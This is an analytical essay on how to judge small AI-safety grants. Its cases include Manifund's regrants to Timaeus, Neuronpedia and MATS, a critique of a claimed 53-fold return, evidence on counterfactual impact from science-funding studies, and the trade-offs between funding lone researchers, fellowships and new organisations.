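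The grantees were already known before these regrants. They had just run a summit for about 40 people in person and 140 online, and Murfet had published dozens of academic articles. Evan Hubinger, the main funder, had mentored Hoogland in the MATS training program. Rachel Weinberg, Marcus Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd added money from their own budgets. The four regrants averaged $35,800, more than twice the program-wide mean.

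| When | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Four Manifund regrantors | $143,200 |
| Autumn 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $455,000 |
| From 2024 | Manifund donors, for a second project | $80,680 of $670,000 requested |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $2 million and $1.5 million |
| July 2026 | Coefficient Giving, to the merged organisation | $160 million, of which $52 million is conditional |

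Richardson put the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant at $500,000, while Manifund (2026) gives $455,000. The lower figure is probably right, because Manifund also says that Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, and the regrants plus $500,000 would exceed that. *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a grant list from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), includes $1,557,000 for Timaeus's operating expenses, which matches the smaller 2025 grant. The $2 million figure comes from Manifund.

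In June 2026, Timaeus and researchers from the alignment team at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that they were forming a nonprofit together, first called Sequent and now Resolution. Coefficient Giving has committed $160 million to it, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the researchers need. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet".

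### What the research found

At the start, Timaeus was mainly unsure whether singular learning theory would be useful for real networks. It explained in its first progress report that the mathematics was well established, but nobody knew whether researchers could estimate the theory's central quantities in large models or whether its predictions would hold there. The final report on the 2023 project, posted on Manifund, called it a major success. Experiments had confirmed the main predictions in several settings. By early 2025, Timaeus could also estimate one of those quantities, the local learning coefficient, which roughly measures how complex a network's solution is, in models with billions of parameters.

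The exploratory grant served its purpose, according mainly to the grantees. Richardson agreed but admitted to having only a shallow understanding of the research.

Practical uses have come more slowly. In 2023 the team expected to produce concrete new alignment techniques within two years. Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, its second Manifund proposal, set out four projects meant to apply the research to real safety problems. With about an eighth of the money it had requested from Manifund, plus grants from elsewhere, the team finished only parts of this plan. Timaeus' *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026) accounts for each project:

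- **Evaluations based on understanding a model's internals:** The team never published its main project because other researchers had independently taken up some of the key ideas. Some of what remained went into a paper on measuring a model's complexity.
- **Detecting backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers:** Timaeus built no detector, but somebody else completed a similar project successfully with a closely related method.
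- **Why training might favour deceptive models:** This led to a position paper and to continuing work on correcting biases in reward models, which score an AI system's answers during training.
- **Jailbreaks that use very long prompts:** The team did not do this project, though it studied related questions elsewhere.

A donor should find this report more useful than most success stories because it records what the team dropped and why. The founders of Resolution, four of whom came from Timaeus and three from AISI, write that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how the most advanced models work. Timaeus easily passes the two-year test for lasting work, but there is still little evidence that it has made any widely used AI system safer.

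### Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia's first grant was much smaller. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, had built it as an online game in which players worked out what individual neurons in GPT-2 Small, an old language model, respond to. In July 2023 Austin Chen gave Lin $2,500 from his own regranting budget. The grant was retroactive, for a working demo that Chen thought would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 at market rates. Chen admired Lin's record of finishing apps but had little idea whether this one would help AI safety. Another Manifund user enjoyed the game but couldn't see how naming neurons would help.

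Lin dropped the game within months. Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, had trained sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret more easily. Lin put the results online as about 295,000 pages, then rebuilt the site as a tool for researchers. Manifund reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use it.

The $2,500 was Neuronpedia's first funding, but it covered very little of the work. Effective Ventures soon approved another $25,000. By 9 February 2024 all the grants had run out, and Lin was paying the bills personally while working more than 70 hours a week, according to Neuronpedia's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*. The Long-Term Future Fund then funded the site, followed by donors including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and an OpenAI grant program, and any of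 them could reasonably be credited with keeping it running.

Bloom had changed direction too. Bergal and colleagues list a $50,000 grant to him for studying decision transformers, models that learn to choose actions. He received another $25,000 through Manifund in July 2023 and used it to release a widely used software library for sparse autoencoders. He now leads work on model transparency at AISI. A reviewer who judged Lin's results against his original application would have called the game a failure, but the site it became is one of the clearest successes of any small funder.

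### The first money for MATS

Manifund tells donors that, in hindsight, the earliest gift to MATS was far more valuable than an extra gift would be today. That may be true, but the main early grant came from a large foundation, Open Philanthropy, which recommended $195,000 for the first program in November 2021. It then provided $1,008,127 for the second cohort, according to its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*, and $2,047,268 for the third.

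The Long-Term Future Fund was also involved early. In 2021 it gave $60,000 in general support to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, where MATS began. In February 2022 it gave $3,600 to Oliver Zhang, one of the organisers, for a mentorship program with Hubinger that was probably an early form of MATS or closely related to it. Its main contribution was $316,000 that June, about a quarter of what it and Open Philanthropy together gave the second cohort. The ARM Fund's *Viktor Warlop, Oliver Zhang* appears to describe the same grant but attributes it to the ARM Fund, and notes that the organisers had already run the program once.

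The fund therefore helped a promising program grow but did not discover it. MATS is also a counterexample to the idea that new projects need small funders because foundations only fund them later.

Credit for Timaeus is also hard to assign. Hubinger backed Hoogland partly because he had mentored him in MATS, so the funders of MATS could claim some credit for whatever Timaeus achieves. If each funder in a chain like this claims full credit, donors will see several impressive track records based on the same few organisations.

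### Two researchers whose results are harder to value

Wentworth's $35,000 grant in 2021 funded his work on the natural abstraction hypothesis but did not lead to an organisation or a large later grant. The hypothesis, which he explains in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, has two parts. The first is that distant parts of the world depend on only a small summary of what happens in any one place. For example, a gas contains a vast number of moving molecules, but somebody across the room usually needs to know only its temperature and pressure. The second is that very different minds will learn roughly the same summaries. If both are true, AI systems will tend to share many human concepts, which would make it much easier to tell them what people want.

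Hubinger evaluated the application and found the work exciting, though he did not expect the analysis to change his mind much about whether alignment might be easy. He would have supported Wentworth anyway, because he wanted researchers with a good record to have "a sort of tenure".

Wentworth worked on the project for six months and then reviewed it publicly in an update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. In one of the main results, he argued that information survives over long distances through deterministic constraints, meaning relationships between parts of a system that hold exactly. He later accepted that he had overclaimed in one place by treating such constraints as if they always gave a small summary. By 2022 he was also a mentor at MATS. The grant helped an influential researcher keep working, but its value depends on whether the theory eventually helps anyone build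 safer AI, which his later funding and reputation can't establish.

The Long-Term Future Fund gave Alexander Turner $30,000 in 2019 and another $30,000 in 2021 for work that included limiting an AI system's side effects. His method, attainable utility preservation, penalises a system for actions that change how well it could pursue other goals, so that it avoids drastic or irreversible steps. It worked in small simulated worlds. By October 2024, Turner was still fond of the research but thought its suggested uses looked quaint. He had expected advanced AI to come from robotics and from agents competing with one another, but it came instead from models trained on language.

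In *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, Turner regrets letting social dynamics distract him and trying to catch up with other thinkers. The fund's evaluator, Oliver Habryka, had doubted the side-effects research from the start. In the report by Bergal and colleagues, he wrote that Turner's theorems on why AI systems tend to seek power had not excited him much either. He thought they were worth having but regretted that their formal presentation had led people to overstate what they proved. But he wanted to see much more research like Turner's 2023 work on steering language models by changing their internal activity.

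A funder could accurately describe the 2019 grant as a failed project or as a successful investment in a person. Funders should decide before the results arrive whether they are paying for the project or the person. Otherwise, almost any grant to someone who stays in the field will look good afterwards. Turner's case is also unusually easy to study because he became prominent and kept writing.

### The 53-fold return

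Manifund goes further than telling the story of Timaeus and puts a price on it. It asks what early donors would have earned if Timaeus had been a start-up and their donations had bought shares in its impact. The calculation has four steps:

1. Credit Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's $160 million grant, or $32 million.
2. Divide this by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023, which gives a 53-fold return.
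3. Multiply the regrantors' $143,000 by 53, which gives about $7.6 million.
4. Compare the result with the $5.2 million budget of Manifund's whole regranting program to date.

Manifund concludes that this one investment would more than pay back everything else. It assumes that all the donations in a year form a single funding round and that Timaeus sells the same share of its impact each year.

The 20% is a guess. Manifund thought Timaeus might deserve about half the credit, judging by the founding team, but chose a lower figure in case the funder was mainly backing Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, who now leads research at Resolution. Irving had announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving to start a new alignment nonprofit, and Resolution's research directors report to him. The share could therefore be well below 20%, or higher. The table shows how the result changes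 with the share, both for the full grant and for the $108 million with no conditions attached.

| Share credited to Timaeus | Return on $160 million | Value of the $143,200 | Return on $108 million | Value of the $143,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13-fold | $1.9 million | 9-fold | $1.3 million |
| 10% | 27-fold | $3.8 million | 18-fold | $2.6 million |
| 20% | 53-fold | $7.6 million | 36-fold | $5.2 million |
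| 50% | 133-fold | $19.1 million | 90-fold | $12.9 million |

If we count the full grant, Timaeus recoups the $5.2 million only if the program deserves at least 14% of the credit. If we count only the base grant, the break-even share is just over 20%, so the share Manifund chose leaves the program very close to breaking even.

The comparison with start-ups also overstates early donors' returns. A start-up usually issues new shares when it raises money, which reduces the fraction that earlier investors own. Suppose each year's donors from 2024 to 2026 had bought new shares amounting to 20% of Timaeus. The 2023 donors would have kept 51% of their original stake (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Their return would fall from 53-fold to 27-fold, and the regrantors' stake would be worth $3.9 million, less than the program's budget.

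A more basic problem is that the $160 million is a cost. When investors value a company highly, they expect customers to pay for what it makes. Resolution's grant is money a foundation will spend in the hope of making AI safer, and might otherwise have spent on other safety work. The return would still be 53-fold if all of Resolution's projects failed, which its founders say could happen.

Later fundraising is some evidence of an early grant's value. Coefficient Giving knew far more about Timaeus in 2026 than the regrantors could have known in 2023, and its grant suggests it expected valuable results. But it confirmed that grant only six weeks after a first conversation, and it was judging a new organisation with new plans. A high return on this measure mostly shows that a regrantor anticipated what one large foundation would like. The measure would also assign almost no value to Wentworth's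 grant, however useful his theory turned out to be, because he never needed millions of dollars.

### How much one success can settle

Manifund is right that a single grant can justify a program if it does more good than the whole program costs, even if every other grant achieves nothing. This assumes that no grant does serious harm and that the good would not have happened anyway. The argument therefore depends on the value of that one grant, and fundraising totals are a poor way to establish it.

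Timaeus and Neuronpedia show that large successes happen and that a regrantor can find them early, but not how often. If each of Manifund's 331 regrants had the same independent chance of producing a success like Timaeus, one such success would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 13,000 to 1 in 60 (95% confidence interval). Across a new cycle of 146 regrants, the size of the latest one, the chance of at least one such success would be between about 1% and 91%. A donor deciding whether to fund next year's grants needs a narrower estimate, and another detailed history of Timaeus wouldn't provide it.

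Even that range is too generous, because Manifund chose this case after seeing how it turned out. Suppose ten programs each have an independent 10% chance of one spectacular success. There is a 65% chance that at least one of them succeeds, and a successful program can then publish a calculation like Manifund's while the others publish nothing. Donors who compare programs by their best stories would fund the lucky one, even though all ten were equally good.

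A whole portfolio's result can also depend on a single grantee. In its 2026 appeal, Manifund estimates returns only for its regrants to Timaeus and Apollo Research. It puts Apollo's at roughly tenfold on $335,000, or $3.35 million. Together the two are worth about $11 million, twice the program's budget. Without Timaeus, which four people backed in August 2023, the total falls to less than two thirds of the budget, and the program would look loss-making by this measure. Manifund's other regrants may have done a great deal of good that nobody has estimated in dollars.

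## Working out what would have happened without the grant

Timaeus and Neuronpedia did well after their first grants, but they might have done well without them. To judge a grant, a donor needs to know its counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened with the grant and what would have happened without it. This difference has to be estimated, because nobody can observe the second outcome.

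A grant can change whether the work happens, when it starts, and whether other funders follow. Without the grant, some researchers would have stayed in a software job and not done the work at all. Others would have found the same money three months later, so the grant only lets them start sooner. A researcher with savings might have started on time anyway, in which case the grant may matter mostly because a foundation notices it and adds more money.

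The value of a three-month head start depends on how long the results stay useful. It adds 5% to the useful life of results that would otherwise have become obsolete after five years, and 25% if they would have become obsolete after one. Manifund considers three months very valuable, citing the forecast *AI 2040*, in which the leading AI company has a three-month lead when it fully automates AI research. But that is a lead over other companies rather than a deadline for safety research, and an earlier start helps only if the project produces something AI companies can use in time.

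### The cost of an additional success

Suppose a $40,000 grant raises a researcher's chance of producing lasting work from 4% to 10%. A fund that makes 100 such grants spends $4 million and can expect ten successes, four of which would have happened anyway. Each of the six additional successes therefore costs about $667,000, compared with $400,000 if all ten are credited to the grants.

| Chance of success without the grant | Additional successes from 100 grants | Cost of each |
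|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | $400,000 |
| 2% | 8 | $500,000 |
| 4% | 6 | $667,000 |
| 6% | 4 | $1 million |
| 8% | 2 | $2 million |
| 9% | 1 | $4 million |

The cost would therefore be $500,000 if the 4% were really 2%, or $1 million if it were really 6%. The 10% is uncertain too, since ten successes in 100 grants are consistent with a true rate from about 5% to 18%.

A fund can also have a high success rate and a small effect. Suppose another fund's grantees succeed 30% of the time, but would have succeeded 28% of the time without its help. Its success rate is three times that of the fund in the example, yet it pays $2 million for each additional success, which is also three times as much. Strong applicants are the most likely to find other money, so this is a real risk for a fund that selects well.

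The cost of each additional success also depends on why 4% would have succeeded without the grant. If those researchers would have worked unpaid, each additional success does cost $667,000. But suppose another fund would have given $40,000 to 40 of the 100 grantees, four of whom would have succeeded, and the other 60 would have given up. The first fund's grants then save the other fund $1.6 million, so the two funds together spend only $2.4 million more and get six more successes, at $400,000 each. A donor should use this lower figure only if the other fund will spend the money it saved equally well.

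### Asking the grantees

Jesse Hoogland, the founder of Timaeus, told Richardson that Manifund's regrants let the team "start months earlier than we otherwise would have". Hoogland was also fairly sure they had helped Timaeus win later grants, because other funders could see who was backing it and why. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably, though not certainly, have raised the other money anyway.

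If Richardson is right, the regrants mainly let the work start earlier, probably by only a few months, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund's larger grant came that autumn. Hoogland's account would mean that they also brought in some of the later money. Neither claims that the research would never have happened without the regrants. Hoogland's statement also appeared in a fundraising post, where there was little incentive to play down the program's effect.

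Fast Grants, an emergency program for COVID-19 research, asked its recipients more systematically. It began in April 2020, made its first decisions within 48 hours, and gave more than 260 grants that year. Its organisers later polled 81 recipients. *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (a16z, 2021) reports that 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and 32% said the grant sped it up by "a few months".

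The organisers were cautious about the 64% figure. They thought most recipients might have found the money eventually, and their best guess was that the program had brought some important work forward by about six months. If half of the 64% would have found other money, the grants decided whether the work happened for 32% of recipients and only sped it up for 64%, the reverse of what recipients reported. Fast Grants also accepted only scientists who ran their own labs or research programs and were already studying COVID-19, whereas most independent researchers have far fewer resources to keep working without a grant.

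Grantees have an incentive to credit the grant, because they may want another one and the person asking often works for the funder. They also stop looking for money once they have it, so they never find out who else would have funded them.

People tend to overestimate what a grant does, even when they have nothing to gain by doing so. McKenzie (2016), in *Can business owners form accurate counterfactuals?*, surveyed entrants in a Nigerian business competition that chose many of its winners by lottery and gave each winner about $50,000. He asked winners how their businesses would have done if they had lost, and losers how theirs would have done if they had won. The lottery had made the two groups comparable, so he could check each group's answers against the other group's actual results.

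Winners overestimated how much the money had helped them stay in business and grow. Losers also greatly overestimated how much it would have helped their firms grow, so gratitude can't fully explain the winners' overestimates. The answers also didn't correctly show which groups of entrants benefited most. A fund that relied on such answers could therefore misjudge both which of its grants mattered and how much they mattered overall.

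A fund would learn more by asking about facts, such as which other applications were pending and how long the grantee's savings would have lasted. It could also ask every applicant, before deciding, what they would do if rejected. Applicants have a reason to exaggerate then too, but the fund can check what the rejected ones do. If 60% of the rejected applicants had said they would leave the field and only 30% left, the fund should be about equally sceptical of the same answer from the people it accepted.

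### Comparing applicants just above and just below the bar

Rejected applicants show what people do without the grant, but a fund can't compare all of them with its grantees, because most were weaker applicants who would probably have achieved less even with the money. Economists and sociologists therefore compare only applicants who scored just above or just below the funding cutoff. If a committee funds everyone who scores at least 80, applicants who score 80 and 79 differ mostly by luck, such as which reviewers they were given. If the two groups' careers later differ, the grant is the likely reason.

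*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) used this method on a Dutch program that gives €250,000 grants to recent PhDs. It compared the lowest-ranked winners with the highest-ranked losers.

| Later outcome | Narrow winners | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Held a full professorship in 2018 | 28% | 19% |

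Over eight years, the narrow winners also received about €180,000 more in later grants than the near misses. This was partly because the near misses applied less often. If they had applied as often as the winners, and the same share of applicants had succeeded, about 15% of them would have won a mid-career grant, up from 10%.

Yet Bol and colleagues found no sign that the first grant led to more publications or citations. A grant can evidently help someone win further grants without measurably improving their research. This weakens Manifund's case for valuing the Timaeus regrants by how much money the team raised later.

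Narrowly missing a grant from the US National Institutes of Health seemed to improve scientists' work. Between 1990 and 2005, 561 junior scientists narrowly won the agency's grants, which averaged $1.3 million over five years, and 623 narrowly missed them. A near miss raised a scientist's chance of permanently disappearing from the agency's records by more than 10 percentage points. But among those who remained, 16.1% of papers published in the next five years by scientists who had narrowly missed a grant were among the most cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers.

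*The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* (Traag, Brady and colleagues, 2025) retested both findings on more than 100,000 applications to six funders in Europe and North America. Among all early-career applicants, 26% of winners and 15% of losers won a later grant. Among those near the funding cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%, a gap of about three points before rounding. A fund that compared its grantees with everyone it had rejected would therefore have overstated its effect almost fourfold. Only 1,699 people were near the cutoff, which left about a 9% chance that winning gave no advantage.

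The apparent benefit of rejection was weaker still. It appeared when Traag and colleagues looked only at people who applied again, but not when they included those who didn't. They suspect that unfunded scientists tend to reapply when their research has gone well, which would make those who reapply look better than everyone who narrowly missed funding. A peer reviewer of *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* added that a single Austrian funder seemed to account for the effect. Funders have little reason to think that rejection helps applicants.

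### Whether these results apply outside institutions

Scientists who narrowly miss a grant often still have a university salary. An independent researcher may have no other way to pay for research, so a small grant could make more difference to whether the work happens. But a former software engineer may have savings or well-paid part-time work, and can apply to several other funds. The Dutch and American grants were also more than six times the size of a $40,000 stipend. Citations are also a poor measure of whether research has made AI safer.

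Many small firms, like independent researchers, lack a secure source of money. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) studied ranked applicants to a US Department of Energy program that gave first-stage grants of about $150,000. Winning one roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, from about 10% to 19%, and firms that were short of money benefited most. Howell thought the award probably did not help mainly by signaling a firm's quality to investors. If AI safety is similar, the money itself may have helped Timaeus raise further funding more than its backers' reputations did. But a foundation judging a new line of theoretical research may depend more on other people's opinions than investors do, since investors can often test a firm's product.

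Howell explains in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy* that the same program's larger second-stage grants had almost no measurable effect. Nearly 40% of first-stage winners never applied for a second-stage grant.

British charities show a similar pattern. Andreoni, Payne and Smith (2013), in *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?*, compared charities that had tied on a lottery fund's formal criteria, so reasons unrelated to quality probably decided which ones got grants. Grants helped smaller charities survive longer and attract other income. According to a working-paper version, the benefits could last several years and might be greater when the grant was seed funding. These studies support making small grants early, but they measure income, survival and patents, and a project can do well on all three without producing useful safety research.

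### The records a fund would need

The Long-Term Future Fund's applicants would have suited a near-miss comparison, which requires funded and rejected applicants near the bar to be similar. According to a reply under the fund's November 2023 list of narrow rejections, grants just above the bar looked much like those just below it.

Outsiders still can't use the list. The managers based each entry on one to three real applications and changed the details, so researchers often can't trace an entry to one person and follow their career. The list also includes only some of the most promising rejections. Many of the fund's grantees are anonymous too, and its payout reports rarely give scores.

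Anyone with access to the fund's private records could make a much better comparison, between applicants who received the same score before and after the bar rose in 2023. An application with an average score of 2.7 would have passed that spring, when the bar was 2.5, but failed in August, when it was 2.9. The managers' standards and the supply of other money may also have changed, but these applicants would still be far more alike than grantees and rejected applicants in general.

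To make such a comparison possible, a fund should keep each evaluator's score from before any discussion, the funding bar on the day of the decision, and the reason for any exception. It should record both the amount requested and the amount offered, since the Long-Term Future Fund regularly offered less than applicants requested. It also needs all applicants' permission to contact them two years later, even if they were rejected, and ask what other funding they found. Somebody who doesn't know who received a grant should then rate the work. None of this requires publishing names. In the study by Traag and colleagues, each funder used a shared script to extract data from its own records, and gave the researchers only totals and averages for each applicant's publications.

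Getting a large enough sample is harder. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 10%, a fund would need about 280 applicants on each side of its funding bar. With 100 on each side, it would miss an effect that size about 60% of the time. Funds could pool their records or study a more common outcome. If 60% of funded and 45% of unfunded applicants were still working in the field after two years, about 170 on each side would be enough.

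A lottery would make the funded and unfunded applicants more reliably alike. The Nigerian competition studied in *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (McKenzie 2017) funded its top-scoring entrants outright, then drew 729 more winners at random from 1,841 semifinalists. Among semifinalists who had wanted to start a firm, the randomly chosen winners were 37 percentage points more likely than the losers to be running one three years after applying, and 23 points more likely to have one with at least ten workers.

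A small-grant fund could also use a lottery to choose among applicants it can't tell apart. It would lose little, since it already rates them about equally, and an evaluator who saw something exceptional in one of them could recommend that person before the draw. The lottery would measure the effect of marginal grants but not of the fund's best ones.

Funders could also help applicants who narrowly miss out. In *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*, an announcement from RoRI, the institute behind the replication, Vincent Traag urges funders to tell these applicants how close they came and encourage them to try again. This would be useful for independent researchers, who may otherwise take a rejection as a judgment of their ability.

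### Funders who wait for one another

When several funders consider what would happen without their money, they can leave good projects unfunded. Suppose two funds like a $50,000 project. Each thinks the other will probably pay, so each sees little benefit in funding it and keeps its money for something else, and the project starts late or never starts.

Manifund calls it "funder chicken" when funders wait for one another to support a project, and says this makes fundraising a slog. Its own regrantors sometimes waited for one another too. A commenter on Manifund's post recalled reading that some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators were less likely to fund a project if they expected Coefficient Giving to support it.

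The commenter proposed repaying a project's first funder out of later grants. If a small fund gives a project $50,000 and a large foundation later gives it $500,000, $50,000 of the larger grant would go back to the small fund. Speculation grants already work much like this within a funding round. One person replied in favour of extending repayment to any donor who had backed an excellent project, whether or not the donor belonged to a particular program.

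An invented example shows how repayment would change a small fund's choices. The two projects below each need $50,000 and are equally likely to succeed if funded.

| | Popular project | Unusual project |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a foundation funds it later | 80% | 10% |
| Expected repayment | $40,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected cost to the small fund | $10,000 | $45,000 |
| Similar grants a $1 million fund could make by reusing repayments | 100 | 22 |

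Repayment removes the reason to avoid the popular project. Supporting that project also adds little cost for funders as a group, because the foundation would usually have paid for it anyway. But four times out of five, the small fund's money only helps the project start sooner. Nine times out of ten, the unusual project would not happen without the grant, but repayment barely lowers the cost of funding it, so funders would still wait for one another to support it.

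Over time, repayment would also give more money to people who are good at predicting what large foundations like. Backers of unusual research would run out of money first, even if they chose equally well. Donors could instead be repaid for excellent results, regardless of who funded the project later. That would avoid this problem, but somebody would have to judge the results, and the early donor might wait years for the money.

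The commenter thought repayment would be useful if small funders were faster than large ones and did more good per dollar. Small funders are often faster, but nobody has shown that they do more good per dollar. If they don't, moving $50,000 from the foundation back to the small fund gains nothing beyond the earlier start. The foundation also has to agree to repay the small fund, although it can already benefit from small funders' early choices without doing so.

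Repayable grants would therefore work best for projects that larger funders are likely to support but slow to pay for. A small fund could use them for those projects and reserve a fixed share of its budget for research that nobody else is likely to fund.

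## Choosing between lone researchers, mentored programs and new organisations

Before comparing applications, a funder has to decide what kind of recipient to fund. A donor with $500,000 could pay a dozen people to work alone for six months, pay for places in a mentored program such as MATS, or provide initial funding for two or three new organisations.

### What $500,000 buys

MATS offers fellows in its winter 2027 program a stipend of $6,400 a month for 12 weeks, or about $18,000 in total. Those on technical tracks also get up to $16,000 a month for computing, or about $44,000 in total. MATS also provides housing, meals, travel, an office and a research manager. If these extras cost $20,000 per person, which is a guess, $500,000 would fund six technical fellows who use all their compute, or eight who use half.

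Company programs cost more. Anthropic advertised a stipend of $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month in compute for each of its 2026 fellows, or roughly $127,000 over four months.

| Use of the money | Cost of each | Number for $500,000 | Months of one person's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month stipend | $40,000 | 12 | 72 |
| Technical place at MATS | About $60,000–$82,000 | 6–8 | 16–22 |
| First grant to a new group | About $167,000 | 3 | About 60 |

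The last row assumes that the groups pay people the same rate as the stipends and spend a fifth of their money on other things. Stipends buy more than three times as many months of work as MATS places, so the choice between them depends on how much better people work with a mentor.

### The case for working alone

Independent researchers can choose their own questions, while universities reward papers that reviewers like and AI companies have products to protect. In the Long-Term Future Fund's 2020 question session, Adam Gleave said that some of his fellow managers worried about such incentives, especially in academia, and were therefore more willing than he was to fund people outside institutions.

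Mentored programs still face some of these pressures. Anthropic has its mentors pitch projects that fit the company's research priorities, and more than 35% of its past fellows have joined the company full-time. MATS draws mentors from many organisations, but it still chooses them. One critic complained that it had dropped nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems of alignment. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, replied that the complaint concerned two people and that experts in their field had advised on the decision. The critic then praised MATS as unusually well run, but still thought it prioritised the wrong research. If the critic is right, MATS repeats the same mistake with every cohort, whereas a dozen researchers choosing their own projects would make different mistakes.

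A stipend is also a cheap way to help someone build a research record. One participant in the 2020 session argued that entry-level jobs in the field are so competitive that a rejection is weak evidence about an applicant's ability. Asya Bergal agreed, and gave this as a reason for her interest in funding independent work. Even MATS, which is meant for newcomers, in practice expects applicants to have produced some research, according to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview with Kidd on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. Applicants who can't do that first research in their spare time need someone to fund it.

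The same participant pointed out that the founders of the first AI safety organisations had no mentors in the field either. Their success shows that people can succeed without mentors, but not how often they do, because those who worked alone and gave up left no organisations to count.

### What a lone researcher lacks

Gleave thought it was "hard for people to do great work independently". He was happy to fund people for a while if they were likely to meet employers' standards within a few years. For longer support, he wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant. If organisations were growing too slowly to hire good people, he preferred to help those organisations grow faster. He said he would be more enthusiastic if independent researchers formed flourishing communities.

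In a 2024 survey by MATS, one former fellow called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and said the program's connections had made a world of difference. Another had tried living on short-term grants and found it too stressful. Alumni valued their peers and mentors more than anything else the program offered.

Working alone also makes it harder to impress employers. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that they relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a reference from a trusted colleague, both of which counted for more than publications. A lone researcher may therefore finish a good paper and still lack the evidence employers value most.

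But some of the same organisations said a three-month fellowship was often too short to tell who could work independently and who did well only under close supervision. Six months of good research done alone would show that someone can work independently. A stipend is therefore probably most useful when the recipient talks regularly to an established researcher who can later vouch for them. Gleave's objection is weaker for these recipients, and for those with a desk in one of the shared offices for safety researchers in London or Berkeley.

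Interviewees also expected AI to reduce demand for junior people who mainly run experiments, and to make skill at choosing research questions more valuable. This could favour independent researchers, who have to choose their own questions, but only if they get enough feedback to learn from bad choices.

### What MATS alumni went on to do

MATS has published more about its alumni than any of the small-grant funds have about their grantees. In its 2024 alumni survey, 49% of respondents were working or interning in AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. About 68% had published alignment research during or since the program, most often as a post on LessWrong.

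Only 72 people answered, 46% of the alumni from the first four programs. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others were still doing such work, to 90%, if all of them were. People who have left a field are probably less likely to answer its surveys, so the true share is probably below 78%.

By August 2026 MATS had 631 alumni. It reported that 75% of those who had graduated before 2026 worked in AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded active AI safety start-ups. Its announcement doesn't explain how MATS counted them or how many alumni it couldn't trace.

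A later survey, in 2025, had 123 respondents. MATS treats the results as an upper bound on the program's impact because engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. When alumni explained how MATS had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A stipend can help with skills and a CV, but it doesn't come with connections or a mentor.

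Publication records avoid the problem of missing replies, but they depend heavily on how long people have had to publish. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* finds that 26 of 42 people in one 2024 group had at least one publication about two years later. In the ninth cohort, 12 of 87 had one after only about six months. Comparing these rates without allowing for the difference in time would make the program look much less successful than before.

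Selection is a bigger problem for measuring what MATS adds. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 but only 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. For summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied and 120 received offers (MATS, 2026). Many applicants strong enough to be accepted would have found work in AI safety anyway. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but people are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise, as McKenzie found in Nigeria.

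Tougher competition hasn't obviously produced better fellows. Kidd said in late 2025 that mentors' ratings and other measures of technical ability had consistently risen. A commenter with long experience at the Long-Term Future Fund thought the quality of the typical participant had fallen, because fewer participants understood why AI might threaten humanity's survival. MATS's own analysis supports neither view, since mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from the sixth cohort to the ninth. But mentors may grade each cohort against their expectations, and they might not be rating the understanding that the commenter cared about.

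The analysis also found that information from applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings across three cohorts. Coding test scores helped predict who was admitted, but not how mentors rated them. The ratings cover only people MATS admitted, who were already fairly similar, so the same information might be more useful for judging a full pool of applicants. Small funds make similar decisions with less information, so their rankings of similar applicants are unlikely to be more reliable.

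MATS could measure its effect better by comparing waitlisted applicants with fellows who only just got in. It put about 63 applicants on the waiting list in 2026, so at that rate three cohorts would give it a comparison group of nearly 190 people.

### Whether organisations are what is scarce

EA Funds makes the case for new organisations in its announcement of the Transformative AI Fund. It expects far more money to reach the field soon, and thinks only organisations that can hire people and run projects will be able to absorb it. The field already has many courses, fellowships and training grants for individuals, but much less support for starting organisations. Good founders are hard to find, but EA Funds thinks early money should persuade more people to try, since most have to weigh months of uncertain fundraising against a safe job. The money should also come soon, because a group needs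 time to grow before it can use a large grant.

Kidd makes a similar argument in *AI safety undervalues founders*, though he declares a conflict of interest because he builds such organisations himself. He reports that fellowship applications to MATS are growing 1.8-fold a year, while the AI safety research workforce is growing only 1.25-fold. His figures suggest that training another dozen people may only increase competition for the same jobs.

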